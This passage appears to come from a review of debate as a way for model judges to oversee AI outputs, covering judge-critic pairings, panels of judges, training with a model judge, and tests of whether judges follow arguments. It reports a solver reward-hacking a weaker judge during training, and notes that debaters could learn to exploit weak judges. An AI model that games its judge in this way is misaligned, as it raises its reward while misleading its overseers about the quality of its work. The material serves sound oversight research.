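The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the first three pairings, and about equally good in the other two. Every debater was better than its judge at producing solutions, but this did not matter. Debate helped mainly because judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

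The judges also used the criticism differently. The researchers recorded whether judges' explanations for correct verdicts showed that they had checked the solution itself. In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairings had done so at least 91% of the time, compared with 31% for gpt-oss-20B and 53% for Qwen3-4B. Those two tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it, and both had checked the solution more often in consultancies.

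The experiment cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics, so the organiser could have skipped the judge, used the critic's verdict, and still got most of the benefit. That would be unsafe with a critic trained to win, since it might object to correct solutions. The judge needs to be able to reject false criticisms, which the critics in this experiment had no reason to make deliberately.

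Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. When the judges could be helped at all, the critic's first statement was enough.

### Panels of models

Adding model judges is cheap, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three and seven judges. They gave a narrow majority of the judges a true general belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half. If every panel followed its majority's belief, the panels would therefore be right about 50% of the time.

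After the debate, panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges were right 53.8% of the time by majority vote and 55.3% of the time when votes were weighted by confidence. Neither figure was significantly higher than before the debate. Panels of seven did not do significantly better.

When the judges had to discuss the debate and agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022). Most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority held the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the judges discussed the debate without having to agree, those in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answers as those in the majority (25.1% compared with 8.2%).

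Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006) in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic personas, which might explain the improvement instead of the mixture of models. Even so, an organiser who wants several model judges has some reason to choose different models, and little reason to make them reach a consensus.

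### Training with a model as the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It received only a solution in the standard method, but also a critic's objections in debate. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

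With the standard method, the rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted steps that the solver had not justified. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained related to the truth for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the standard method. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the standard method and that result.

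The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training. Debate took longer to reach the peak, partly because half of the training went to the critic.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the normal judge. It improved the results when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. This improvement differs from the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing, but their experiment involved no training.

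Debaters can also learn to exploit a weak judge instead of informing it. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, on both right and wrong solutions. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. Some of the difficulty was therefore in convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

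Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable. They also point out that persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to detect where there is no definite answer, as with value judgements. Their results support using debate to train models on mathematics, but do not yet show that it would work on the tasks where developers most need it.

### Knowing the answer or following the argument

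A model judge, like a human one, can reach the right verdict without using the debate. If a judge already knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and still gets those right after the debates, an overall score of 92% means it got only 12 of the 20 questions where it needed help right, or 60%.

Kenton and colleagues found that their judge solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. They also note that when a critic finds a flaw in a solution, the judge still has to work out whether the final answer is correct. A correct verdict in this experiment may therefore reflect the judge's mathematical ability as well as its assessment of the argument.

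The simplest precaution is to ask the judge for an answer before the debate and report results separately for questions it first got right and wrong. An overall figure such as the 78.5% for persona judges is weak evidence of what the debate contributed unless there is a comparable figure from before it. This comparison is particularly important when, as in that experiment, the same model is both debater and judge, because the judge may already have the debaters' information.

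Instilling a false belief makes the judge start with the wrong answer more often, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. A better test uses facts the judge cannot have learned. Experiments with stories hidden from the judge are an attempt at this, but published stories may have been in the model's training data, so an organiser should write new ones.

The organiser can also write two versions of each story. In one, Mara learns of the sale on Monday and lies to her brother on Tuesday. In the other, she learns of it on Wednesday and tells the truth. The versions are otherwise identical, and each gets its own debate. A judge who relies on a general impression of Mara will give the same verdict in both debates and be right exactly half the time. To do better, the judge has to respond to what differs between the debates.

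This test shows whether the judge uses the evidence, but not whether it notices bad reasoning. To test that, the organiser can keep the correct answer and change the argument for it. In one of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues start with two solutions that both reach the right answer, one of them better explained. They then break the reasoning in the better solution without changing its answer. A judge that follows the reasoning should now prefer the other solution, while one that looks only at the final answers has no reason to switch.

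Neither test shows whether the judge merely trusts the critic. An organiser can check this by adding false criticisms to correct solutions and seeing how often the judge rejects them. As with human judges, a written explanation is weaker evidence, because the judge may have reached the verdict in another way.
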